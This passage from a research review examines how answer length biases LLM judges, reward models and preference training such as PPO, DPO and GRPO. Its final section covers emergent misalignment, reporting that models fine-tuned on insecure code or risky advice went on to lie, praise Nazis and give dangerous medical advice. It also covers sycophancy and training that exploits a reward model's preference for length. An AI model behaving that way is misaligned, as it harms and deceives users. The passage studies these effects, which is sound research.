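Keough did not control for length and lists this as a limitation. In a sample of 1,200 responses, the rank correlation between length and sycophancy was 0.178, or about 3% of the variation in ranks. It was much stronger in some categories, reaching 0.548 when users backed a false statement by claiming authority and 0.510 for unethical proposals. It was positive in four of the other five categories and −0.163 in the fifth, demands for praise, because the most sycophantic responses there were short and effusive.

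This reversal is evidence that length alone does not explain the judge's scores. If the judge simply gave more points for more words, longer responses would score higher in every category, but they scored lower when users demanded praise.

But the reversal does not rule out a smaller length bias. The correlation in each category combines any judge bias with the real relationship between length and flattery. If the short responses to demands for praise really were much more flattering, the correlation could be negative even if the judge added some points for length.

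The high correlations are also weaker evidence of bias than they appear. They occur in the two categories that ask for something harmful, where a model can refuse. Keough had three more LLM judges score the 1,200 responses and searched the written reasoning of all four. The judges remarked that the user had asked for nothing harmful in fewer than 0.5% of votes in these two categories, compared with 20% to 52% in the other five. Refusals are short and get low sycophancy scores, while responses that go along with the request are longer and get high ones. This alone could produce a strong correlation, and a length regression would then remove part of the behaviour that Keough wanted to measure.

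Length threatens some of the main findings more than others. It probably doesn't explain the high scores on demands for praise, since longer responses scored lower there. The comparisons between generations and between instructions are harder to assess, because the correlations don't show whether those groups differed in length. The fact-checking procedure is a particular concern because it told models to write out their checks before answering, so the judged responses were probably longer if they included that text. Keough found that the short instruction worked better than the procedure in seven of the eight variants, with average scores of 1.16 and 1.42 respectively. Length could account for some of that difference.

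A better check would compare responses to the same prompt. Keough's human ratings cannot settle the question because the five raters included Keough and three relatives, and their severity ratings correlated only weakly with the judge's (0.23).

### Longer answers as part of the aim

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to follow a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Experts wrote or approved 2,782 example answers, and their judgements also yielded 5,386 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers trained a baseline model without this material, a second model with the examples, and a third with both examples and pairs. Three senior experts compared the models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written each answer.

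The table compares the baseline, whose answers averaged 152 words, with the two tuned models. In the remaining judgements, the experts declared a tie or said both answers had failed.

| Training data | Average words | Longer than baseline | Tuned model preferred | Baseline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 340 | 79% of prompts | 51.3% | 14.4% |
| Examples and pairs | 335 | 89% of prompts | 45.8% | 12.7% |

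The more a tuned answer exceeded the baseline's in length, the more likely it was to win, with a correlation of 0.355 for the model trained on examples alone and 0.245 for the one trained on both. Sencar and colleagues argue that greater length may be part of the intended effect. Under their framework, answers should give context, distinguish settled from disputed scholarly positions, and avoid oversimplifying, all of which takes words. The experts' guidelines also listed completeness and quality of reasoning as criteria. If they are right, length is a mediator, and correcting for it would remove some of the improvement that the training was meant to produce. But they concede that they cannot rule out a separate preference for wordiness.

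The formula from the first section gives an idea of how much such a preference could explain. The most length-biased judge in Soumik's padding test chose the longer answer about 72% of the time, counting a tie as half. If the experts had been equally biased and the tuned models no better than the baseline, the tuned models would have won 63% and 67% of the comparisons that had a winner. They actually won 78% in both cases, so a bias of that size would account for roughly half of their advantage over an even split. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these experts' length preference, and it assumes that the tuned answers were longer equally often in the comparisons that had a winner.

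Sencar and colleagues also point out that the two tuned models wrote answers of almost the same average length, so length cannot explain any difference between them. But that difference was not statistically significant, and the similarity in length does not rule out length as an explanation for the much larger gap between the tuned models and the baseline. The reversal test that Yang and colleagues used on legal texts would be more informative. If the experts still preferred the tuned model's answers to longer ones from the baseline, length alone could not explain their preference.

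### One ablation, two scoring methods

The empathy experiment in *Detection != Reliable Control* used Gemma 2 9B and a pattern that distinguishes replies showing an understanding of someone's experience from replies that don't. It removed (ablated) this pattern at every layer while the model answered 50 prompts and, for comparison, removed five random patterns, one at a time. The answers averaged 66 words without the empathy pattern and 100 words without a random one.

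GPT-4o rated each answer's understanding and warmth from 1 to 7. A classifier trained on human empathy labels also scored understanding from 0 to 2. The table shows how much lower the scores were after removing the empathy pattern than after removing a random one.

| Held equal | GPT-4o, understanding | GPT-4o, warmth | Classifier, understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.404 | −0.240 | −0.199 |
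| Length | −0.173 | −0.073 | −0.292 |
| Length and prompt | −0.133 | −0.003 | −0.193 |

GPT-4o gave about 0.0067 more points for each additional word, so answers 34 words shorter would lose about 0.23 points, more than half of the original drop in understanding. With length and prompt held equal, a third of that drop remained and was no longer statistically significant. Its 95% interval ran from −0.35 to +0.08, which is compatible with no effect but also with most of the original one. The drop in warmth disappeared almost entirely.

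The classifier reads 64 tokens, or about 50 words. The average answer was longer than that even after the ablation, so for a typical answer the classifier read about the same amount of text in both conditions. Its scores were slightly lower for longer answers, which is why adjusting for length alone made the drop larger. Adjusting for both length and prompt gave an estimate close to the raw figure, with an interval from −0.35 to −0.03.

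The researchers based their claim on the classifier for two reasons. Its scores do not depend on length, and the drop was about as large as the difference it normally finds between Gemma's answers to emotional and neutral prompts, a contrast it is known to detect. They claim only that shorter answers do not fully explain the loss of understanding. The ablation may have changed other things, such as how specific the answers were. A classifier applied only to the opening would also miss any understanding expressed later.

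### What a second instrument adds

A length regression must estimate how much the judge rewards each extra word, which is difficult when the two groups barely overlap in length. In the empathy experiment, the ablation shortened almost every answer. A stricter check compared averages for each prompt, but it had to extrapolate to an ablation that left length unchanged, which hardly ever happened. It gave a similar drop on the classifier (−0.22), with more uncertainty (p = 0.06). The result depends less on such estimates when the instrument does not reward length, because its raw scores already show a drop.

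A second LLM judge does not provide the same protection, because it may share the first one's preference for longer answers. Yoon and colleagues found a similar disparity with GPT-5.2 as the judge, so the result does not depend on GPT-5-mini, but both models may favour longer answers. Their refusal counts are more useful here, because a response's length does not change whether it is a refusal. On the prompts closest to the safety boundary, the original Gemma refused 22% of the time in English and 33% to 53% of the time in the other five languages, which confirms part of the disparity without a helpfulness score. On the other two sets of prompts, refusal rates differed much less between languages, so the evidence for a disparity there comes mostly from the judge's scores.

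The second instrument must also be able to detect the property being measured. Soumik's tests with padded and shortened answers show why ignoring length is not enough. A judge that chose at random would show no preference for padding, but it would also fail to detect when an answer had lost half its content. The empathy classifier could not reliably distinguish between the replies in 16 pairs that were equally warm but differed in how specifically they showed understanding. It can therefore support a claim about the large drop after the ablation, but if a weaker intervention leaves its score unchanged, that intervention may still have had an effect too small for it to detect.

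## Length in reward models and preference training

A length bias in a reward model can do more damage than one in a judge, because training changes a language model's behaviour to increase its reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model assigns rewards to the language model's answers. The usual RLHF algorithm in 2023 was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which includes a KL penalty that grows as the language model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

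### Where the reward gains came from

Researchers noticed early that RLHF makes answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from length. They trained Llama 7B models in three settings: WebGPT (questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions with preferences derived from upvotes), and RLCD (conversations with machine-generated preferences).

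They sorted the answers from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide and, within each bin, subtracted the average reward before PPO from the average after. The mean of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, estimates how much the reward rose at equal length. The rest of the gain came from answers moving into longer bins, which already had higher rewards before PPO.

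| Setting | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Total reward gain | Share of gain at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 0.82 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 0.89 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 0.94 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers after PPO were as short as those before it. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, and found shares of 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before PPO and had little room to grow.

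These shares describe the reward model's scores, so they don't show how much better the answers became for a reader.

### A reward for length alone

In their best-known experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

R(y) = 1 − | length(y)/L − 1 |

The reward is highest when an answer has the target length L. The researchers set L at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. LLM judges then compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. For comparison, the researchers also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table gives win rates against the starting model, with average tokens in brackets.

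| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward model in all three settings, so a win rate of this size is not evidence that a reward model has learned anything about content.

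Training for length must have changed something in the answers besides their length, because on both WebGPT and RLCD the model trained on the formula wrote shorter answers than the longest-of-eight method and still did better with the judges. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible, because rambling or repetition would have moved the model far from its starting point, and adding description let it write more with less penalty. Their explanation fits the weaker results without the penalty on WebGPT and RLCD, but they did not test it directly.

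The experiment also doesn't show that the two trained models were equally good. The judges compared each one only with the starting model, and they may have had a length bias themselves.

### Early attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to PPO, including a stronger KL penalty, an explicit length penalty, leaving long answers out of training, and rescaling the rewards. Most of these made answers shorter than standard PPO did, but the answers were always longer than the starting model's, and the reward was always lower than with standard PPO. Penalising length or leaving out long answers often stopped the reward from rising at all.

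Changing the preference data sometimes worked better. One method balanced the data so that the preferred answer was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. On Stack, PPO with the resulting reward model cut the average answer to 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and judges preferred its answers to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, it only reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.67 to 0.62.

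Another method added training pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question was ranked above a preferred answer to a different question. This lowered the correlation between length and reward in all three settings (from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT) without reducing accuracy. The benefit after PPO was inconsistent, with win rates against standard PPO of 49% on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 44% on RLCD.

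### How a reward model learns to favour length

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )

Training minimises −log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ), where σ is again the logistic function, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. The formula includes which answer was preferred but not why.

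Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the training pairs, and the reward model can detect only which answer is longer. It adds a bonus b to the longer one. The average loss is lowest when σ(b) = 0.6, so

b = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

The bonus for longer answers is the same whether people liked the length itself or the longer answers happened to be better. In the data that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer won 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. A reward model trained only on length would learn bonuses of 0.23, 0.39 and 0.54.

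A reward model that also recognises good content needs a smaller length bonus, because content already explains why many of the longer answers won. The length bias therefore depends on how hard the content is to learn as well as on the imbalance in the data. Of the three settings, WebGPT had the smallest imbalance but the highest correlation between reward and length, at 0.72. In all three, the difference in reward stayed close to zero for most training pairs. Where it was large, it usually favoured the longer answer, even when that was wrong. If a reward model has learned little else, even a small length bonus can account for most of the variation in its scores.

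Splitting test pairs by length makes a reward model's bias toward longer answers easy to see. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that an ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B was right about 81% of the time when people preferred the longer answer and 57% when they preferred the shorter one. For one built on Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 81% and 48%.

### Repairing the reward model

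In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) use a product of experts: they train a large reward model alongside a small one and multiply their outputs to predict each preference. They add random noise to the small model's inputs, which obscures their meaning but leaves their length visible. When length alone is enough to predict the preferred answer, the small model already accounts for the preference, and the large one learns little from that pair. When the shorter answer wins, the large model has to learn to predict the preference from something other than length. After training, they discard the small model and use only the large one for PPO.

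The repair removed 55% to 59% of the length that ordinary PPO had added on two datasets, using a model tuned on Alpaca's instructions. Human raters preferred the resulting answers to those from ordinary PPO 57.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The correlation between reward and length fell only modestly, for example from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA.

The small model may also have learned more than length. The accuracy of this "bias-only" expert rose from 56.4% with 560 million parameters to 66.7% with 7.1 billion, and recognising the longer answer shouldn't require a larger model. If the small model does learn other features, training would push the large model less to learn them.

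**Subtracting the average reward at each length.** *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrects a reward model's scores without changing the model. It treats each score as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. The method scores a large set of answers, fits a smooth curve of reward against length, and subtracts from each answer's score the curve's value at that answer's length.

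Suppose a long answer scores 2.0 and a short one scores 1.4, while the average scores for answers of those lengths are 1.5 and 0.7, respectively. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.5 for the long answer and 0.7 for the short one, so the short answer now ranks higher.

The best version raised the scores of 33 reward models on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs, by 3.11 points on average, though a few models lost up to about a point. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The correction depends on the assumption that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If longer answers are better, the curve includes some of their quality and the correction removes it.

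*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) later found a more practical problem when it applied the correction to five reward models and used them to pick the best of several answers to each prompt. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the average correlation between reward and length across all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction.

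The two measures can disagree because some prompts call for longer answers than others. A curve fitted to all answers mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Training and best-of-n selection depend only on differences between answers to the same prompt.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) estimated the average difference between a reward model's activations for wordy and concise correct answers, and removed the component along that direction before the final score was computed. This reduced the average within-prompt correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval's prompts and from 0.076 to 0.007 on mathematics. The length-controlled win rate of the selected answers rose for four of the five reward models. The researchers had to estimate a new direction from similar prompts for the AlpacaEval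 test, so one correction may not suit every kind of text.

**Comparing prompts instead of answers.** Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, add training pairs in which the answer stays the same and the prompt changes:

P(x₁ preferred to x₂, given y) = σ( r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y) )

For a preferred answer of 120 words, the method adds a length limit that the answer breaks, such as "use at most 50 words", to the prompt. It then trains the reward model to score the answer higher with the original prompt than with the modified one. For a rejected answer, it adds a length requirement that the answer meets, and trains the model to score the answer higher with the modified prompt. Because the answer is the same in both cases being compared, a fixed bonus for length cannot predict which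 prompt should give the higher score. The model has to learn length as something a user can ask for, separately from quality.

The reward model trains on these pairs together with the original ones. Cai and colleagues report that it is more accurate than reward models trained with earlier fixes, and that a version for direct preference optimisation produced both shorter answers and the highest win rates for quality. Any imbalance in the original pairs remains, and the added pairs can only counteract it.

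In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used rewritten answers to separate length from content. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write new versions of the answers, some with the same content at a different length and others with worse content at the same length. They classified a pair as length-biased if more than half of the same-content rewrites reversed a reward model's choice, and 47% of the pairs met this criterion. They then retrained reward models on about 412,000 comparisons drawn from the rewrites.

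On human-rated pairs in which the preferred answer was much shorter, accuracy rose from 25% to 49% after the repair. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 49% to 51%, where guessing would give about 50%. The repair evidently removed the preference for length, but these tests give little sign that the model learned to recognise better content. This may be partly because the new labels came from a reward model's reversals rather than from people.

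All these methods aim to make length matter less, which is a mistake when a question calls for a long answer. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* argues that earlier methods lowered accuracy for this reason, and proposes adjusting the influence of length for each query.

### Do current reward models still favour length?

The newest test, from September 2026, still found that most of the reward models it covered strongly preferred responses with superficial features such as greater length and heavier formatting. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) collected pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had chosen against those features. Four of five publicly available reward models agreed with people on only 20% to 36% of these pairs, and the fifth agreed on 51%. Adjusting each model's final layer to reduce its reliance on such features raised agreement by an average of 18 percentage points.

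The low scores somewhat overstate the bias. Longer answers are often better, so a sensible reward model may use length as weak evidence of quality. Such a model would do badly on pairs chosen because the longer or more formatted answer lost. The test also doesn't separate length from formatting, and several of the models date from 2024.

Fein and colleagues isolated length more cleanly by using mathematics problems, where an answer can grow without becoming more or less correct. They compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one of 171 words, and with a wordier correct one of 477. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. All five models they tested showed a length bias, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured longer answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training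 data to counter length bias, penalised length and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one.

Still, one of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, tended to give longer answers higher rewards on a broad set of prompts, with a correlation of 0.27. Both results can be true because extra words often add content in ordinary answers, but they added none in the mathematics test. Developers therefore need to test a reward model on the kind of text it will score.

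### Length in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't need a separate reward model. It treats the change in an answer's probability during training as the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and β scales the reward. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the model to predict which answer people preferred.

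An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio is a sum over tokens. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred answer by 0.02. A 200-token answer gains 0.1 × 200 × 0.02 = 0.4 in reward, four times the 0.1 that a 50-token answer gains.

The sum magnifies changes in both directions, because lowering the probability of a long rejected answer also has a large effect. It doesn't make answers longer by itself, but answers tend to grow when the preferred ones in the data are usually longer, a pattern the sum makes easy to exploit.

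Length bias can compound if developers use DPO's implicit rewards to label data for another round of training. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. After the researchers subtracted a suitable length penalty from the rewards, the chosen answers were on average 21 characters shorter.

Park and colleagues proposed a length penalty for DPO in 2024, now usually called R-DPO. It starts from the aim of maximising reward minus α times the answer's length. Working through the algebra gives DPO's usual prediction with one extra term:

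P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( DPO margin + α( |y⁺| − |y⁻| ) )

The DPO margin is the difference between the two implied rewards, and |y| is the number of tokens. Despite its plus sign, the length term discourages length because it makes the model learn more from pairs in which the shorter answer won. The size of each update is proportional to the error, which is one minus the predicted probability that the preferred answer wins. At the start of training the DPO margin is zero, so without the length term the error is 0.50. With α = 0.002, if the preferred answer is 150 tokens longer, the predicted probability rises to σ(0.3) = 0.57 and the error falls to 0.43. If the preferred answer is 150 tokens shorter, the error rises to 0.57.

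SimPO, which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same year, changes the reward itself:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x)

SimPO's reward is β times the average log-probability per token. In the earlier example, raising each token's log-probability by 0.02 adds 0.002 to the reward, whatever the answer's length. SimPO also drops the starting model from the formula and requires the preferred answer's reward to exceed the other's by a fixed margin. Some kinds of padding can still increase the reward, because adding highly predictable tokens raises the average.

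R-DPO's results depend on its setting and on the data. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), it shortened answers by only 6% in a model trained with repeated rounds of DPO. In *BA-DPO* (2026), it removed 77% to 89% of the length that DPO had added, but overcorrected the model's preference between answers of different lengths, so that the model slightly favoured the shorter one.

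### Length in GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that became popular for training models to reason. For each question, it samples a group of answers and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The original form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so every token in answer i receives a weight of Aᵢ / |yᵢ|.

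Suppose one of four answers is correct and has a reward of 1, and the other three have a reward of 0. Each wrong answer then has an advantage of −0.58. This is divided by the answer's length, so the weight per token is −0.0058 for a wrong answer of 100 tokens but only −0.00058 for one of 1,000 tokens. Among correct answers, the same division gives each token a stronger push when the answer is short. The formula therefore encourages shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. If average length grows during training, part of that growth may come from this formula rather than from deeper reasoning.

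Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), a correction published in 2025, removes the division by length. Each token's weight is then the answer's advantage, apart from a constant factor that is the same for all answers. This follows from maximising expected reward, because the gradient contains the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over tokens. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In the example, every token of a wrong answer now has a weight of −0.25, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000.

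Dr. GRPO does nothing about a reward model that favours length. Developers sometimes subtract a length penalty from the reward, but this can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points for every 100 tokens. The strongest penalty had these effects:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
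| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. GRPO without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedging takes extra words, and that reward models already favour confident answers. The result comes from only one small language model and one reward model, but each setting had four training runs.

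Testing a repaired reward model only on a fixed set of answers doesn't reveal this kind of damage. Lamparth and colleagues proved that the results on such a set can be identical whether the repair later improves the trained model, moves the bias to another feature or makes the answers worse. The outcome depends partly on the language model being trained. They propose using the repaired reward model for selection or a short training run, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. They reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

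### Which gains survive length control

Some of the gains from preference training remain after controlling for length, and a few studies found larger gains once they reduced the length bias. In the AdapAlpaca comparison, more than half of DPO's gain remained. Huang and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they changed the rewards used for training. They used a reward model to select the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained on these pairs with DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with average answer length in characters in brackets.

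| Language model and reward model | Before DPO | DPO, original rewards | DPO, calibrated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 23.9% (1,967) | 41.8% (2,404) | 51.4% (1,867) |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 23.9% (1,967) | 41.0% (2,438) | 50.5% (1,858) |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 47.0% (1,521) | 62.8% (2,365) | 69.5% (1,798) |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 47.0% (1,521) | 63.2% (2,106) | 70.5% (1,780) |

Even with the original rewards, the models' length-adjusted scores rose by 16 to 18 points. With calibrated rewards, the Llama models did even better and wrote slightly shorter answers than before DPO, so longer answers cannot explain their improvement.

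Length-controlled win rates measure how much a judge likes the answers, and the improvement in them didn't extend to eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Average scores on those tests fell in every case, though usually less with calibrated rewards. For Gemma trained with GRM's rewards, the average dropped from 63.7 to 55.3 with the original rewards and to 58.3 with the calibrated ones.

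Kim and colleagues' results also suggest a real gain, but it is harder to explain. PPO with their original reward model raised the ordinary win rate from 25.7% to 28.5%, with almost no change in length. With the repaired reward model, the win rate reached 32.6% and the answers were about half as long. A judge's preference for long answers could not have produced this result. Brevity alone doesn't explain it well either, because a model trained with a rival repair wrote answers of about the same length and had a win rate of only 11.3%. Yet the repaired reward model scored close to chance on RewardBench, so it's unclear what the language model learned from it.

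When methods still differ in answer length, a judge's scores may not be enough to determine which is better. In *BA-DPO*, the judge's average scores for the 8-billion-parameter models rose with answer length, from 4.9 for the starting model to 6.7 for the method with the longest answers. Ordinary DPO scored 6.5, and the new method, which produced shorter answers, scored 6.1. The new method's lower score could reflect worse answers, the judge's preference for length, or both.

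## Fine-tuning data and the fast repair of emergent misalignment

The length of the training answers can affect a fine-tuning experiment's result, even though ordinary fine-tuning has no reward for a model to inflate. A recent example is research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. Several teams found that a small amount of good data reverses the misalignment. Rao and colleagues found the same, but then noticed that their good answers were much longer than their bad ones.

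### What emergent misalignment is

Researchers first demonstrated emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Training on secure code for the same requests did not have this effect. Later studies produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow datasets.

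In the usual test, the model answers eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", many times each. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50, so nonsense doesn't count.

The evidence for emergent misalignment is good, but the effect does not appear consistently in every model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that cause it. For 12 of these datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o using insecure code, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with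 more than 200 billion parameters.

Low rates of misalignment need to be compared with the rates found after harmless fine-tuning. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, describes models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic or scatological preferences. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of these models' coherent answers met the criteria for misalignment, although the training data contained nothing malicious.

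### Repair with a little good data

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small amount of further training can reverse emergent misalignment. The researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, representing a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

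The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests, where some kinds of bad behaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

The good data doesn't have to resemble the harmful data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They misaligned models with harmful data from one combination, then trained them on good answers from each of the 12 combinations. Most combinations brought the misalignment rate close to zero. Their main model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which Rao and colleagues also used.

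One possible explanation for the fast repair is forgetting. A commenter on *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment*, by Tennant, Timm and colleagues, asked whether any further training, even on unrelated text, would overwrite what the model had learned from the harmful data. Testing this requires a control model trained on neutral text.

A good result on the eight questions can also hide misalignment that returns under a different prompt. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat, it gave almost no misaligned answers to those questions. Asking for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code data, raised the rate about tenfold, but only to 0.41%. The rebound can be far larger when developers mix safety data into the harmful data instead of training on it afterwards. In *ContextLift* (2026), mixing cut misalignment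 from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%, but one sentence hinting at the harmful data's subject raised it to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine.

### The experiment with longer safe answers

Rao and colleagues studied what happens when a model alternates between good and bad training. They used 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky and a safe answer. The risky answers came from an earlier study, and GPT-4o wrote the safe ones. Training had three phases, in the order bad-good-bad or good-bad-good. The researchers kept the model's original weights fixed and trained small added matrices called LoRA adapters. One version had a single adapter of the smallest possible kind, and another had larger adapters throughout the model.

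During training, they sampled 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions. GPT-4o mini scored these 400 answers, using the usual thresholds of 30 for alignment and 50 for coherence.

In the bad-good-bad runs, misalignment rose sharply in the first phase and dropped sharply after about 40 safe examples. It then stayed low in the third phase, even though the model was training on the same risky answers that had first misaligned it. The safe data seemed to have repaired the model and made it resistant to further misalignment.

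Rao and colleagues found that the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, so they made a new version of the safe data in which each answer had about as many tokens as its risky counterpart. After training on these shorter answers, the model became misaligned again when retrained on the risky data. They report similar trends with medical advice.

Their abstract describes this as rapid repair "largely disappearing", which is broader than the results support. Good data evidently still repaired the models, which "once again became susceptible to repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment", according to the discussion. The lasting protection clearly disappeared, but it is less clear whether the repair also became slower.

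This outcome is easier to understand if models readily learn broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* argues that they do, because behaving badly everywhere is a more stable and efficient solution for the model than behaving badly on only one subject. If so, we would expect a model to return to misalignment when it is trained on the harmful data again, and only the earlier resistance needs explaining.

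### Was it length, or what the extra words contained?

Rao and colleagues write that they preserved the meaning of the safe answers, but they don't report the original lengths, how they shortened the answers, or any check of the content. These omissions matter a lot for financial advice, where a safe answer is often longer because it mentions risks, suggests alternatives and recommends professional help. If shortening removed some of that material, the new data were less cautious as well as shorter, and the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of caution.

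Shorter answers also mean less safe text in total, even with the same number of examples, so the protection might have depended on the amount of training rather than the length of each answer. In *ContextLift*, including the same safety examples twice left misalignment at 22.1%, 39.8% and 59.1% when the prompt hinted at the harmful subject, no better than before. This suggests that quantity alone does not always help, but the experiment mixed safe and harmful data, and repeating an example adds no new content.

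Training on long safe answers may not be enough to protect a model. In the good-bad-good runs, the model also trained on these answers before the risky ones, yet it still became misaligned, and its misalignment rates fluctuated more. The protection may require the model to have been misaligned and repaired first, or it may vary from run to run.

Rao and colleagues' result could plausibly be due to chance, because they used one base model and mainly one dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of their 12 open models twice with different random seeds, and three showed significant misalignment in only one of the two runs. Rao and colleagues would need several runs with each version of the safe data to rule out chance.

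Length may also have affected the test, because a model trained on long answers may write longer test answers, which have more room for a caveat. An answer stops counting as misaligned if its alignment score rises from 25 to 35, so a modest change in wording can look like a complete repair. Comparing the lengths of the test answers before and after the matching would show whether this explanation is plausible.

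*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examined why studies disagree about whether mixing in harmless data prevents emergent misalignment. Much of the disagreement came from the short prompts in the standard eight-question test. Lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the test may poorly estimate how well any repair works on longer requests.

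There appears to be no reply to Rao and colleagues yet, and no replication of their length-matched run. A good replication would compare short and long versions of the same safe advice, and of the same risky advice. If length itself provides the protection, long risky answers should also make misalignment harder to repair. Han included a length-matched training run in the Korean study covered in the next section.

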